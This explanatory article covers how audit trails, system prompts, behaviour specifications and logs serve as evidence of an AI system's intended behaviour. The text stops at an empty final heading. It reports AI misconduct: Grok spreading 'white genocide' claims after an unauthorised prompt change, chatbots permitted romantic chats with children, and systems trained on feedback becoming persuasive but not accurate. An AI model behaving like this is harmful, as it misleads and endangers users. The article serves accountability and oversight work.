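# Internal audit trails and logs as evidence of how an AI system was designed to behave

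## What the records are and what they can show

An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records from which a reviewer can reconstruct what changed in a system, when it changed and who authorized it. For an AI system, these records include design documents, sign-offs, the history of the system's settings, and logs, which software creates automatically as events happen. They become evidence when a system causes harm or breaks a rule and someone has to establish how its makers meant it to behave. The company that built or ran the system holds most of these records and may have a lot to lose from what they show.

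Much recent work on such records concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how, after a failure, an organisation often cannot reconstruct which version was live, who approved it or why someone changed it, because the traces are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, or because nobody captured them. The paper proposes a single chronological record that is tamper-evident, meaning that a later alteration could be detected even if nothing prevented it.

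### Intent, deployment and conduct

An inquiry into an AI system has to answer three questions that are easy to confuse: what the responsible people intended the system to do, what configuration was running at the relevant time, and what the system then did. A company can release a configuration it didn't intend, or release the intended one and find that the system does something else.

Evidence of intent comes first from design records, the documents that state what a system should do. They include specifications, internal policies, guidelines for the people who rate a model's answers, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's message. Some developers also write a behaviour specification, a general account of how their models should act. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one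 for its Claude models a constitution. EU law includes a wider range of documents. The AI Act's definition of "intended purpose", reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers the use the provider specifies in its instructions for use, its technical documentation and its promotional or sales materials, which can include brochures.

Outsiders seldom see the most detailed design records. A transparency survey that *SpecEval* (2025) cites found that 12 of 14 developers disclosed which behaviours they permit, restrict and prohibit, but few disclosed a detailed specification. *SpecEval* suggests that liability may be one reason, since a written standard can make it easier to hold a developer responsible.

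A design document alone shows only that someone once wanted the system to behave a certain way. To show that the organisation adopted the design, an investigator needs governance records of who approved, waived, changed or objected to what, when, and why. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish approvals from waivers, which permit a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope, and from attestations, which are signed statements that, for example, an evaluation is complete. Each entry should record who made the decision, the reasons, the exact model or deployment it covers and any conditions. Ordinary engineering tools track code versions and test scores closely because developers need them, but they tend to omit these governance details, and approvals often remain in email.

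The configuration history shows what was deployed and when. It is the dated sequence of deployed configurations, each consisting of the exact model version, system prompt, settings, tools and filters in use at a given moment. Software records much of this automatically when an engineer releases a change, so in practice much of the history is a kind of log. It has to show which users had each configuration as well as when, because companies commonly release a change to some users before others. They do this with a feature flag, a switch in the software that turns a function on for a chosen group, so two customers who open the same app at the same minute may be talking to different configurations.

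Investigators use operating logs to establish how the system behaved. The logs can show the request it received, the answer it returned, the database it queried, and whether a filter was triggered, depending on what the company chose to record.

One document can help answer more than one of these questions. A system prompt is a design record because it states what its writer wanted, and once loaded it is also part of the deployed configuration. A prompt found in a company's files is evidence that someone wrote it. An investigator still needs the configuration history to show that it ran, and a governance record to show that the writer had authority to speak for the company.

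### Why a written design does not settle conduct

In conventional software, an engineer writes the rules that the program executes, so someone can usually trace a departure from the specification to a line of code. Developers of a trained model instead write down aims, then use examples and feedback to adjust the model until its behaviour comes close to those aims, without writing the behaviour itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore holds that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do, and it describes two ways the result can differ from what they intended.

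One is goal misspecification, where the target used in training only approximates the real one. In an experiment that the report cites, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the model learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. A design record from that project would have accurately shown that the researchers wanted an agent that collects coins. Good training results would not have exposed the problem either, because going to the coin and going to the spot looked identical until the coin moved.

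Developers concede the point about their own documents. The Model Spec is partly a target, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and the company does not claim that its models already meet it in full. The company usually writes it to describe behaviour somewhere between the present and three months ahead. It gives four reasons why its released models depart from the text:

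- Training may lag behind an update to the document.
- Training can inadvertently teach something that conflicts with it.
- No training process covers every situation that real use throws up.
- A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly somewhere new.

These are different findings for an investigator. If training lagged, the text may be newer than the model, and the investigator can compare dates to find the version that developers had when they trained it. If the model learned the wrong lesson, the dates will match and no design record will reveal the fault. Departures from the text are not rare. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured compliance at between 72 and 89 per cent across six OpenAI models.

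Anthropic's document has the same standing. Askell and Carlsmith present *Claude's Constitution* as a description of the company's intentions and warn that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". They add that the text itself is likely to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places, which better training would not fix. *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarises tests by Zhang and colleagues that found such problems in specifications more generally. The tests put models through scenarios that forced a choice between values. These exposed contradictions and ambiguities, even among models trained on the same specification, and where models disagreed strongly the specification usually had a flaw. A system may therefore break a rule on one reading but not on another, so the investigator has to settle what the rule meant before asking whether the system followed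 it.

The text may also differ from what people wanted when they wrote it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents write, distinguishes the intent of the responsible people from the requirements they state. The requirements capture only part of the intent at the time of writing. They can be incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and they can go out of date when people change their minds. There are two further gaps between the requirements and the real world. A program may pass its tests but still violate the requirements, or the developers may have assumed conditions that differ from the real ones in a way that determines whether the program does what they wanted.

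A design record documents *R*. Inferring *I* from it is fairly safe, at least where the document predates the dispute, because its writers were trying to state what they wanted and their colleagues relied on the result. OpenAI, for example, trains models towards the Model Spec, evaluates them against it and wants people to be able to use it to diagnose incidents. Inferring conduct from *R* is less safe, since it assumes that the training worked, that the tests caught what training missed and that the system was used in conditions like those tested. A system may therefore have behaved in ways its specification prohibits, and a bad answer does not by itself show that the company wanted it.

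OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes the model and leaves out much of the surrounding product, such as memory features, monitoring and policy enforcement. A company that builds on someone else's model, such as a bank or hospital that adds its own prompt, data and filters, needs its own design records, because the developer's document cannot show what the company intended.

### Who uses the records

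The same files serve people with quite different decisions to make.

| Who | What they must decide |
|---|---|
| Internal reviewers, such as risk and compliance staff | Whether the system stayed within its approved scope, and whether colleagues followed the release procedure |
| Outside auditors | Whether the company's controls exist and work as it claims, often on evidence that the company supplies |
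| Regulators | Whether the system operated in line with its intended purpose, and whether the company met its legal duties |
| Litigants | Whether the evidence supports a claim or a defence, including what the company knew and whether its conduct caused the loss |
| Incident investigators | What happened, in what order, and what change would stop it happening again |

These decisions depend on different records. An incident investigator may find the answer in the logs and care little who signed the release form. That form may be the best document in the case for a claimant who alleges negligence, particularly if someone wrote an objection on it.

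Internal reviewers can usually open the files, while a claimant depends on legal procedure to get them. Three terms from US practice recur in disputes over AI records. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence on request. Under *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it covers any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter in a dispute. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019) dates the underlying duty from when an organisation reasonably anticipates litigation or an investigation. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, and Coastal Carolina University's *Spoliation* includes significant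 alteration in its definition.

### An invented example: the mortgage assistant

The following invented case adapts a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues. A bank fine-tunes a provider's language model (trains it further on the bank's own material) to answer customers' mortgage questions, while human loan officers make the final lending decisions. A customer follows the assistant's guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable for that person's income and risk profile. The dates, the prompt versions and the rule against recommending a product are not in the original scenario.

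- **1 February.** The bank approves a design. The assistant may explain products and estimate affordability, but it must not recommend a product.
- **5 February.** Version 13 of the system prompt goes live.
- **3 March.** An emergency change puts version 14 live without the required approval. It adds an instruction to suggest the best-fitting product.
- **10 March.** The assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage.

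The dates are consistent with the assistant recommending a product because version 14 instructed it to, but they are also consistent with other explanations. Version 14 may have reached only some customers, and this one may have been using version 13. An engineer may have withdrawn version 14 before 10 March. The assistant may have followed a sensible procedure but made a bad suggestion because it looked up a wrong eligibility rule in the bank's product catalogue. Whoever wrote version 14 plainly intended the assistant to suggest products, but whether the bank also intended this depends on what authority the writer had. Even a perfect audit trail would leave some of these questions open because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, a trail establishes the sequence of events without showing that one caused another.

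An investigator would want these records:

- The design of 1 February and its sign-off, for the exact wording of the rule, any definition of "recommend", and any conditions that the approvers attached.
- The full text of versions 13 and 14. It matters whether version 13 stated the rule against recommending or left the model to work it out.
- The change record for 3 March: who asked for the change, who released it, what emergency they cited, and whether anyone sought approval afterwards.
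- The configuration history from 5 February to 10 March, including feature flags and withdrawals, to fix which prompt, model version and settings served this customer at the minute of the conversation.
- The log of the conversation, with the customer's messages, the assistant's replies, the product data it retrieved and any filter that intervened.
- The test results behind the original approval, and in particular whether any tester tried to coax a recommendation out of the assistant.
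- The complaint and the underwriting file, for the reasons the mortgage was unsuitable and for how much of the customer's income and risk profile the assistant had to go on.

The bank holds nearly all of these records. The customer may have a screenshot, and the provider of the underlying model may have kept some of its own.

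## Finding the intended behaviour in design documents

In the mortgage case, the design the bank approved on 1 February and the prompt that went live on 3 March give opposite instructions about recommending products. Such conflicts are common because a company states its aims for an AI system in many places, for different readers, and seldom reconciles them. An investigator who stops at the first document that answers the question may well be relying on the wrong one.

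### The order of work

Five steps guard against that mistake:

1. List every document that states an aim, including drafts and superseded versions. Titles are a poor guide, since a rule about what the system may do can sit in a contractor's training slides or in a comment beside a line of code.
2. Date each document. Staff may write it, approve it and release it weeks apart, and the investigator needs all three dates.
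3. Establish who had authority to issue it. A release policy that names the approvers for each kind of change is more useful here than an organisation chart.
4. Establish whether anyone put it into effect. For a prompt, the proof is the configuration history. For a guideline to raters, it is evidence that raters worked from that version and that their ratings went into training the model in question.
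5. Resolve the conflicts that remain.

A US senator's request to Meta is a good model for the first four steps. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, asked for every draft, redline and final version of the company's chatbot standards, including regional variants, and for the policies that came before and after the standards. He also asked for a list of every product and model they governed. For changes to the text, he asked who decided, when and why, whom they notified, and what then changed in the products. The question about product changes matters as much as the others, because someone can edit a policy without changing the software that is supposed to follow it.

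Investigators resolve conflicts between documents last, after the third step has checked whether each document had the required approval. Version 14 of the mortgage prompt conflicts with the design of 1 February, but it fails the third step because it went live without that approval. The design therefore still states what the bank had decided, unless the bank's emergency procedure gave whoever wrote version 14 the power to depart from it. Lawyers and engineers often assume that a newer and more specific text replaces an older and more general one. An investigator who applied that rule first would conclude that the bank wanted its assistant to suggest products.

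When two documents conflict and both were authorised and in effect, the narrower one usually governs, because its writers had that situation in mind. Some general documents reverse this by setting their own order of precedence. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks the company's rules above a developer's prompt, and the prompt above a user's request. If neither document takes precedence, the investigator should record that the company gave inconsistent instructions and not choose between them.

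### What each kind of document proves

| Document | Good evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | The general policy that a developer wanted its models to follow | Parts may be aspirational, and the text may be newer than the model |
| System prompt | The instruction that the model received, once the configuration history shows that it ran | Its author may have lacked authority, and many lines only patch faults noticed in testing |
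| Rater and content guidelines | Which outputs staff rewarded or let pass during training | They often mark the limit of what the company tolerates, which may be far from what it wants |
| Training objective | What the training process rewarded | It is usually a measurable stand-in for the real aim |
| Risk assessment | Which harms staff foresaw and which they accepted | Authors may copy old text or list remote risks for completeness |
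| Launch approval | That someone with authority accepted a particular version, on stated conditions | The approver may have read only a summary |
| Change ticket | Who asked for a change, when, and the reason they gave | The reason may be three words long, and the change may never have gone live |
| Staff messages | What individuals knew, wanted or objected to | Writers guess, exaggerate and pass on what they heard from others |
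| Marketing | The use that the company invited customers to make | It oversells, and companies rewrite it without notice |

The best evidence of what the company had decided on a given day is a launch approval that identifies the deployed version and attaches the design it covers. Prompts and rater guidelines come next if staff were using them, because people had to act on their wording. The behaviour specification ranks a little lower because it covers many products. A training objective is weak evidence of intent, though it is a good guide to why the model turned out as it did. Risk assessments and tickets mostly help explain the stronger documents.

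Staff messages and marketing are at the bottom of that ranking, but they matter more for other questions. For example, a claimant who has to prove that a company knew of a danger will get more from one email in which an employee raised it than from a signed design. Content guidelines are particularly useful to outsiders. In *15th August 2025*, a comment on the leak of Meta's standards, Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best available on how these systems can be expected to behave, and regretted that companies keep them confidential.

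Aspirational text is hard to tell from a real requirement because both use the same verbs. One check is whether anyone measured compliance with the sentence, or could have. A line such as "the assistant treats every customer fairly" may be sincere, but it had little influence on the product if no test, rater instruction or filter corresponds to it.

A sentence deleted from a draft shows that the company considered the idea. The company may have rejected it, moved it to another document or thought it too obvious to include. A reader can usually tell which from the tracked changes and comments.

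Documents written after an incident are the least reliable evidence of earlier intent, because their writers know what went wrong and may expect a lawsuit. They are still good evidence of what the company wants now. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also limits their use. A claimant cannot cite a later fix to prove negligence or a defective design, but a judge may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this.

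Public text needs dating too, because web pages change. For example, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT's memory feature as making the chatbot "more helpful as you chat". According to a footnote, OpenAI has since changed the wording in the product's settings to refer to relevance and personalisation, so anyone who read only the live version would miss the earlier wording.

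### Intended purpose in EU law

In most disputes, documents are evidence of what people intended, but under the EU's AI Act some documents also help to define a system's intended purpose in law. Article 3(12) takes that purpose from the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and includes the setting and conditions of use. A provider whose brochure offers a system for screening job applicants will therefore struggle to argue that its engineers intended it only for scheduling.

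The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, and for many products that label depends on the intended purpose. The Act also treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a departure from that purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the level of detail in a system's logs must suit the purpose too.

The definition is hard to apply to general-purpose systems because their makers offer them for almost anything. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, told CEE Legal Matters that such a provider could argue that it never designed its system for a particular high-risk use, even if it failed to prevent that use. Savova thinks the argument fails if the provider's documentation refers directly to high-risk uses. A list of suggested customers in a sales deck could therefore change the provider's legal position.

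The definition does not say which of its sources takes precedence when they conflict, as instructions and advertising can. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes such a conflict in a US case, decided under different law, about a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot on a two-lane road, although the instructions warned drivers to use it only on divided, limited-access highways. The software let drivers switch it on elsewhere, and Tesla had said in a 2016 film that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In June 2025 the court held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because Autopilot worked on roads it was not built for. That August the jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame. A written limit is much weaker evidence of intent when the company could have built the limit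 into the product and did not.

For high-risk systems, the Act also prescribes what the provider must write down. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* reproduces the basic duty: the provider must draw up the documentation before it puts the system on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. The file has to be good enough for the authorities to assess whether the system complies. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, several of which bear directly on intent:

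- the intended purpose, the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions
- the general logic of the system and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- what the developers designed the system to optimise for, and the trade-offs they made
- the output they expected, and its quality
- test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign
- the instructions for use

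The technical file required by Annex IV of the EU AI Act must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, risk management and changes over the system's life, according to a Hogan Lovells client summary. It is unusually valuable to an investigator because it should include the reasons for the design and the problems its makers expected, which an ordinary specification leaves out. However, providers write the file to demonstrate compliance, so they have an incentive to describe the design favourably. Files from smaller firms may also be less detailed, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and mid-sized companies supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified form.

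Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service. The European Union's *Article 18* page gives the start date for this duty as December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the provider must also keep the quality-management documentation, the declaration of conformity and, where an outside certifier took part, that body's decisions and the changes it approved. The required records do not include staff messages or discarded drafts, and they include a system prompt only if it forms part of the technical documentation. Because the provider must keep the file current, an investigator should ask for the version in force on the day of the event and compare it with today's.

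The 2026 amendments have since limited how far a provider can rely on its own description of a system. They ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material, or if its design makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. For this ban at least, a provider can therefore be in breach even if its documents never mention such material.

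### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' version of the story, the document was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It permitted chatbots, among other things, to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

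Much of the procedure is easy here, because Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, according to the document, legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. The last step is disputed. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

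"Erroneous" could mean that a drafter inserted text the approvers never noticed, that they accepted the text and later regretted it, or that a separate policy forbade the conduct and nobody reconciled the two. Approval of a 200-page document does not show that each approver read each example, which helps Meta's case. But the same standards declared it unacceptable to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone had evidently thought about where to draw the line, which makes a simple slip less likely. The redlines and the policy that Stone referred to would help greatly in deciding between these readings.

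The standards also carried a caveat that the permitted outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The document is therefore evidence of what Meta was prepared to tolerate, which is weaker than evidence of what it was aiming for. But a rater who followed it would have had no reason to mark such an answer down, so training would have done little to discourage it. Jonathan Skrmetti, the Tennessee Attorney General, who led 44 attorneys general in writing to AI companies, made a similar distinction in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*. He said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter for the people running a company to adopt guidelines that authorise the conduct. Stone said that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged. Those are better evidence of its wishes than the deleted ones, since the company looked at them again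 under public pressure and kept them.

More evidence came from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over harm to children. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) describes emails and messages, filed by the state in January 2026, in which safety staff objected to romantic chatbots. According to one summary of a February 2024 meeting, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed". Another message reported that he wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers. Zuckerberg wrote none of the filed documents, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The headline overstates this evidence, because the filing was the state's argument and no court had yet ruled on it.

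The New Mexico First Judicial District Court has since ruled on the wider case in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), after a jury trial that ended in March and a second phase before a judge in May. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew of their sexual exploitation on its services. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and the judge added $567 million in August. According to KSL NewsRadio, the judge also ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta said it would appeal. An order about future conduct does not settle whether the passages in the 2025 standards were a mistake, so an investigator would still have to test Meta's explanation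 of them.

### The Model Spec in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI. In an amended complaint that October, their lawyers used successive versions of OpenAI's behaviour guidelines as evidence of design decisions. TIME quotes guidance from July 2022 that required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. It also quotes the May 2024 version, issued shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4o, which said "the assistant should not change or quit the conversation" but forbade the model to encourage self-harm. The complaint alleges that a later revision, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) dates to two months before Adam's death, removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content.

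eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reported that OpenAI at first declined to discuss the specifics and said that it continuously refines its systems. In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of the terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

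The dated texts are good evidence that OpenAI changed its written instructions, but they do not show why. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that it was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The wording is also consistent with a belief that cutting off a person in distress can do harm. Drafts, advice from clinicians and the reasons recorded at approval could distinguish between these explanations. TIME adds that the family will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Test results and staff warnings matter more for that than the guidelines do.

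The Model Spec can also run up to three months ahead of the released models. If OpenAI already worked that way in early 2025, a revision made two months before Raine's death might describe a model he never used. The family would need training and release records to match each version of the text to the model in use on a given day.

OpenAI's defence also relies on design documents. To call a use "unintended", a company has to point to a text that sets out the intended use, such as its terms of use. As with Tesla's highway warning, this raises the question of what the company did to keep the product within the stated limit.

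Other plaintiffs have also used the Model Spec. Florida's complaint describes it as setting the policies and requirements for developing and deploying ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI calls it partly a target. The state also alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally chose which features went into production. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else, including the claim about Altman, "upon information and belief". The launch approvals would confirm or refute that claim. In October 2026 eight more states sued, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

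### Grok and the unauthorised prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. The next day xAI stated that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy, and had bypassed the usual review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

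If that account is right, the deployed prompt shows what its author wanted but not what xAI had decided. The mortgage bank could say the same about version 14. A company embarrassed by a change it had approved would also like to call it "unauthorised", so that claim needs evidence. An investigator would want the review history, the list of people who could release a prompt, and the time between discovery and reversal. xAI's statement named nobody and included none of these records. In February 2025, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. A second bypass within months suggests weak controls, which makes the May explanation more believable but xAI's supervision harder to defend.

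Publishing prompts helps outsiders date the text, but it doesn't prove that nothing else influenced the model's behaviour. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI attributed them to old instructions in code that ran upstream of the bot.

### What leaked documents revealed at Volkswagen

The best-known case of concealed design in software is Volkswagen's "defeat device", code in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, so the deception is no longer in dispute. *How They Did It*, published that year by Contag and colleagues, explained how the code worked.

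The researchers studied the software in the cars' engine controllers and the function sheets, technical documents that describe what each part of that software does. The sheets were never meant for the public, but copies had circulated among enthusiasts who modify engines. The crucial function had a name related to engine acoustics. It compared the distance the car had travelled with the time since it started, and the car left its clean mode if the values fell outside ranges that matched the standard test cycles. The researchers then wrote a program to search for this mechanism in about 900 versions of the software, and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years.

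The researchers inferred the function's purpose from how closely its conditions matched the test, a match that engine noise did not explain well. The function's label was no help, but the inference did not require a written admission of cheating in the sheets. The researchers still needed the code, because the sheets described what a function could do, while the values stored in each car's software determined whether it did so. The same method can be applied to the parts of an AI product that people write by hand, such as prompts, filters and the code that routes requests, but it works poorly for the trained model itself, which has no readable list of conditions to compare with a document.

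### Whose intention counts

A sceptic could object that a company has no single intention to find, because companies have no minds and the people inside them disagree. In the New Mexico filing, Meta's head of child safety policy argued in January 2024 that creating under-18 romantic AI characters for adults was neither advisable nor defensible. The global safety head agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers. Others at the company were building romance chatbots that under-18s could use. Inferring "Meta's intention" from such a file looks like choosing whichever employee suits the argument.

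The usual reply is that organisations settle disagreements through procedures, so the intention that counts is the one that an authorised person approved and staff then put into the product. Overruled objections still matter as evidence of what the company knew. This is a good working rule, and it explains why dates, authority and deployment are checked before conflicts. It also limits what second-hand messages can prove. When a Meta employee wrote that managers had refused parental controls "stating Mark's decision", this showed that managers invoked Zuckerberg's authority. Establishing whether he had made that decision requires a separate record, since people sometimes cite the boss to end an argument.

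The rule works less well in two situations. In the first, approvers accept the same text for different reasons, one because it reduces legal risk and another because it keeps users talking. Approval then shows what the company decided but not why, which is a serious gap in a case like Raine's, where the family alleges a motive. In the second, the deployed design differs from the approved one, as happened at the bank. The approved design counts as the intended one at first, but not indefinitely. If a manager with power over the assistant learned of version 14 on 4 March and let it run, then by 10 March the bank had arguably adopted it. The investigator should therefore find out when each responsible person learned of the change and what they did next.

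## Deciding what the system must log

A company has to choose what its AI system will log before it knows what will go wrong, and nobody can later recover a detail that the software never recorded. The safest approach is to list the questions a reviewer would ask after a failure, then work out which fields, the separate items of information in each log entry, would answer them.

### A log entry for 10 March

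The table shows a full log entry for the reply in which the mortgage assistant steered the customer to an unsuitable product. The values are fictional. Two of the fields contain a hash, which is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. If the data change, the hash changes too.

| Field | Value in the entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Event 884213, conversation 55102, sixth reply | Which other records belong to this event? |
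| Time | 10 March, 14:32:07 UTC | What else was happening at that moment? |
| Customer and channel | Customer code C-7F31, mobile app | Whom did the reply affect? |
| Rollout group | Group B, feature flag for prompt version 14 on | Did the change of 3 March reach this customer? |
| Model | Requested: "mortgage model". Served: fine-tuned version 6 | Which model wrote the reply? |
| System prompt | Version 14, with the hash of its text | What standing instructions did the model have? |
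| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3 (low randomness), 400-word limit | How far could chance have affected the wording? |
| Input | "My income goes up and down. Which mortgage should I take?" | What did the customer ask and disclose? |
| Retrieved material | Two-year tracker, catalogue revision 31; eligibility rules, revision 9 | What information did the assistant rely on? |
| Tool call and result | Affordability calculator. Sent: income 38,000, deposit 20,000. Returned: maximum loan 171,000 | What did the assistant do before it replied? |
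| Output | "The two-year tracker is the best fit for you." | What did it tell the customer? |
| Filter decision | Advice filter version 4: score 0.41, blocks at 0.70, passed | Did a safeguard examine the reply? |
| Human review | None; no transfer to a loan officer; no override | Did anyone check or correct it? |
| Approval in force | None for version 14 (emergency change 303). Latest approval: 1 February | Had anyone with authority accepted this configuration? |
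| Previous entry | Hash of event 884212 | Has anyone altered the sequence? |

This entry shows that the customer was using version 14 and that nobody had withdrawn it by then, neither of which the dates established. It also shows that the customer mentioned an irregular income and that the assistant gave the calculator a single figure. A reviewer can compare revision 9 of the eligibility rules with the rules the underwriters used. To find out whether the assistant would have made the same suggestion under version 13, someone would have to replay the conversation.

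Several fields only point to data stored elsewhere. "Version 14" is useless to a reviewer if the bank has since overwritten that version, so the bank has to keep every version of its prompts, product data and filters for as long as any log refers to them.

Other fields record that nothing happened. If the software logs a filter only when the filter blocks a reply, a reviewer who finds no entry can't tell whether the filter passed the reply or was off. An empty field for human review is ambiguous in the same way.

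Leaving the identifiers and the retrieved material out of the log causes real trouble. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployed system that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged its use of tools, but nobody could match those logs to the applicants' cases. Its document store also held a superseded policy, so the system demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal audit, not security testing, found both problems. A case number and a document revision in every entry would have made them much easier to find.

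The model field needs two values, the name the company requested and the dated version that answered, because a company may request a general name and let the provider choose the version. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) includes both values in its proposed log format but makes them optional. That is a poor choice for evidence of design, since a reviewer who doesn't know which model ran can't connect its behaviour to any test or approval.

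*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, lists fewer mandatory fields: the system's ID, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. The software also reports a gap if logs don't link to a system version or if they cover only a sample of events. Sampling is enough to spot trends, but a bank that logged one conversation in a hundred would probably have no record of this one.

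### From pretraining to monitoring

The entry for 10 March refers back to decisions that people made weeks or months earlier, so the trail has to begin well before the first customer. Ojewale and colleagues set out what to record at five stages of a language model's life:

- **Pretraining**, when a developer first trains the model on a very large body of text. The trail covers where each part of the data came from, its licence, how the developer filtered it, the training configuration, and the test results that justified release.
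- **Choice of a base model.** A company that adapts someone else's model records its exact version, the terms of use, the intended and excluded uses, and who is responsible for the project.
- **Adaptation and evaluation.** This stage covers the versions of the training data, prompts and filters, what the tests did and did not examine, and the decision that the system was ready.
- **Deployment.** The trail shows what went live, where, for which users and with which settings, and who had the power to change or withdraw it.
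- **Monitoring.** Staff record routine checks, complaints and incidents, including who looked into each one, what evidence they used and what they decided.

The mortgage bank controls only the last four stages and depends on its model provider for the first. At the monitoring stage, the trail should also include the logging and retention policy. Without it, a reviewer can't tell whether an entry is missing because nothing happened, because the software wasn't logging such events, or because the bank deleted the entry on schedule.

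Ojewale and colleagues give approvals and waivers the same model and deployment identifiers as the technical events, so a reviewer can match each release to its approval and see which came first. For high-risk systems, they also suggest a software-enforced rule that requires an approval of the right scope before any deployment. Such a rule would have stopped version 14 on 3 March or forced its author to record a waiver with a name and a reason.

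If the bank had granted version 14 a 48-hour waiver, the waiver would have lapsed on 5 March, five days before the conversation. It would take both the waiver and the configuration history to show that the prompt stayed in use after its permission expired, because the first alone would look like proper authorisation and the second like an ordinary release.

One weakness of the governance entries is that people write them, and someone in a hurry can type just "emergency". Even an entry that brief records who made the decision and when, so an investigator knows whom to interview. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library to show that a company can capture both kinds of entry with modest effort, but they leave to future research how auditors would use such trails and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour.

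### What AI agents add

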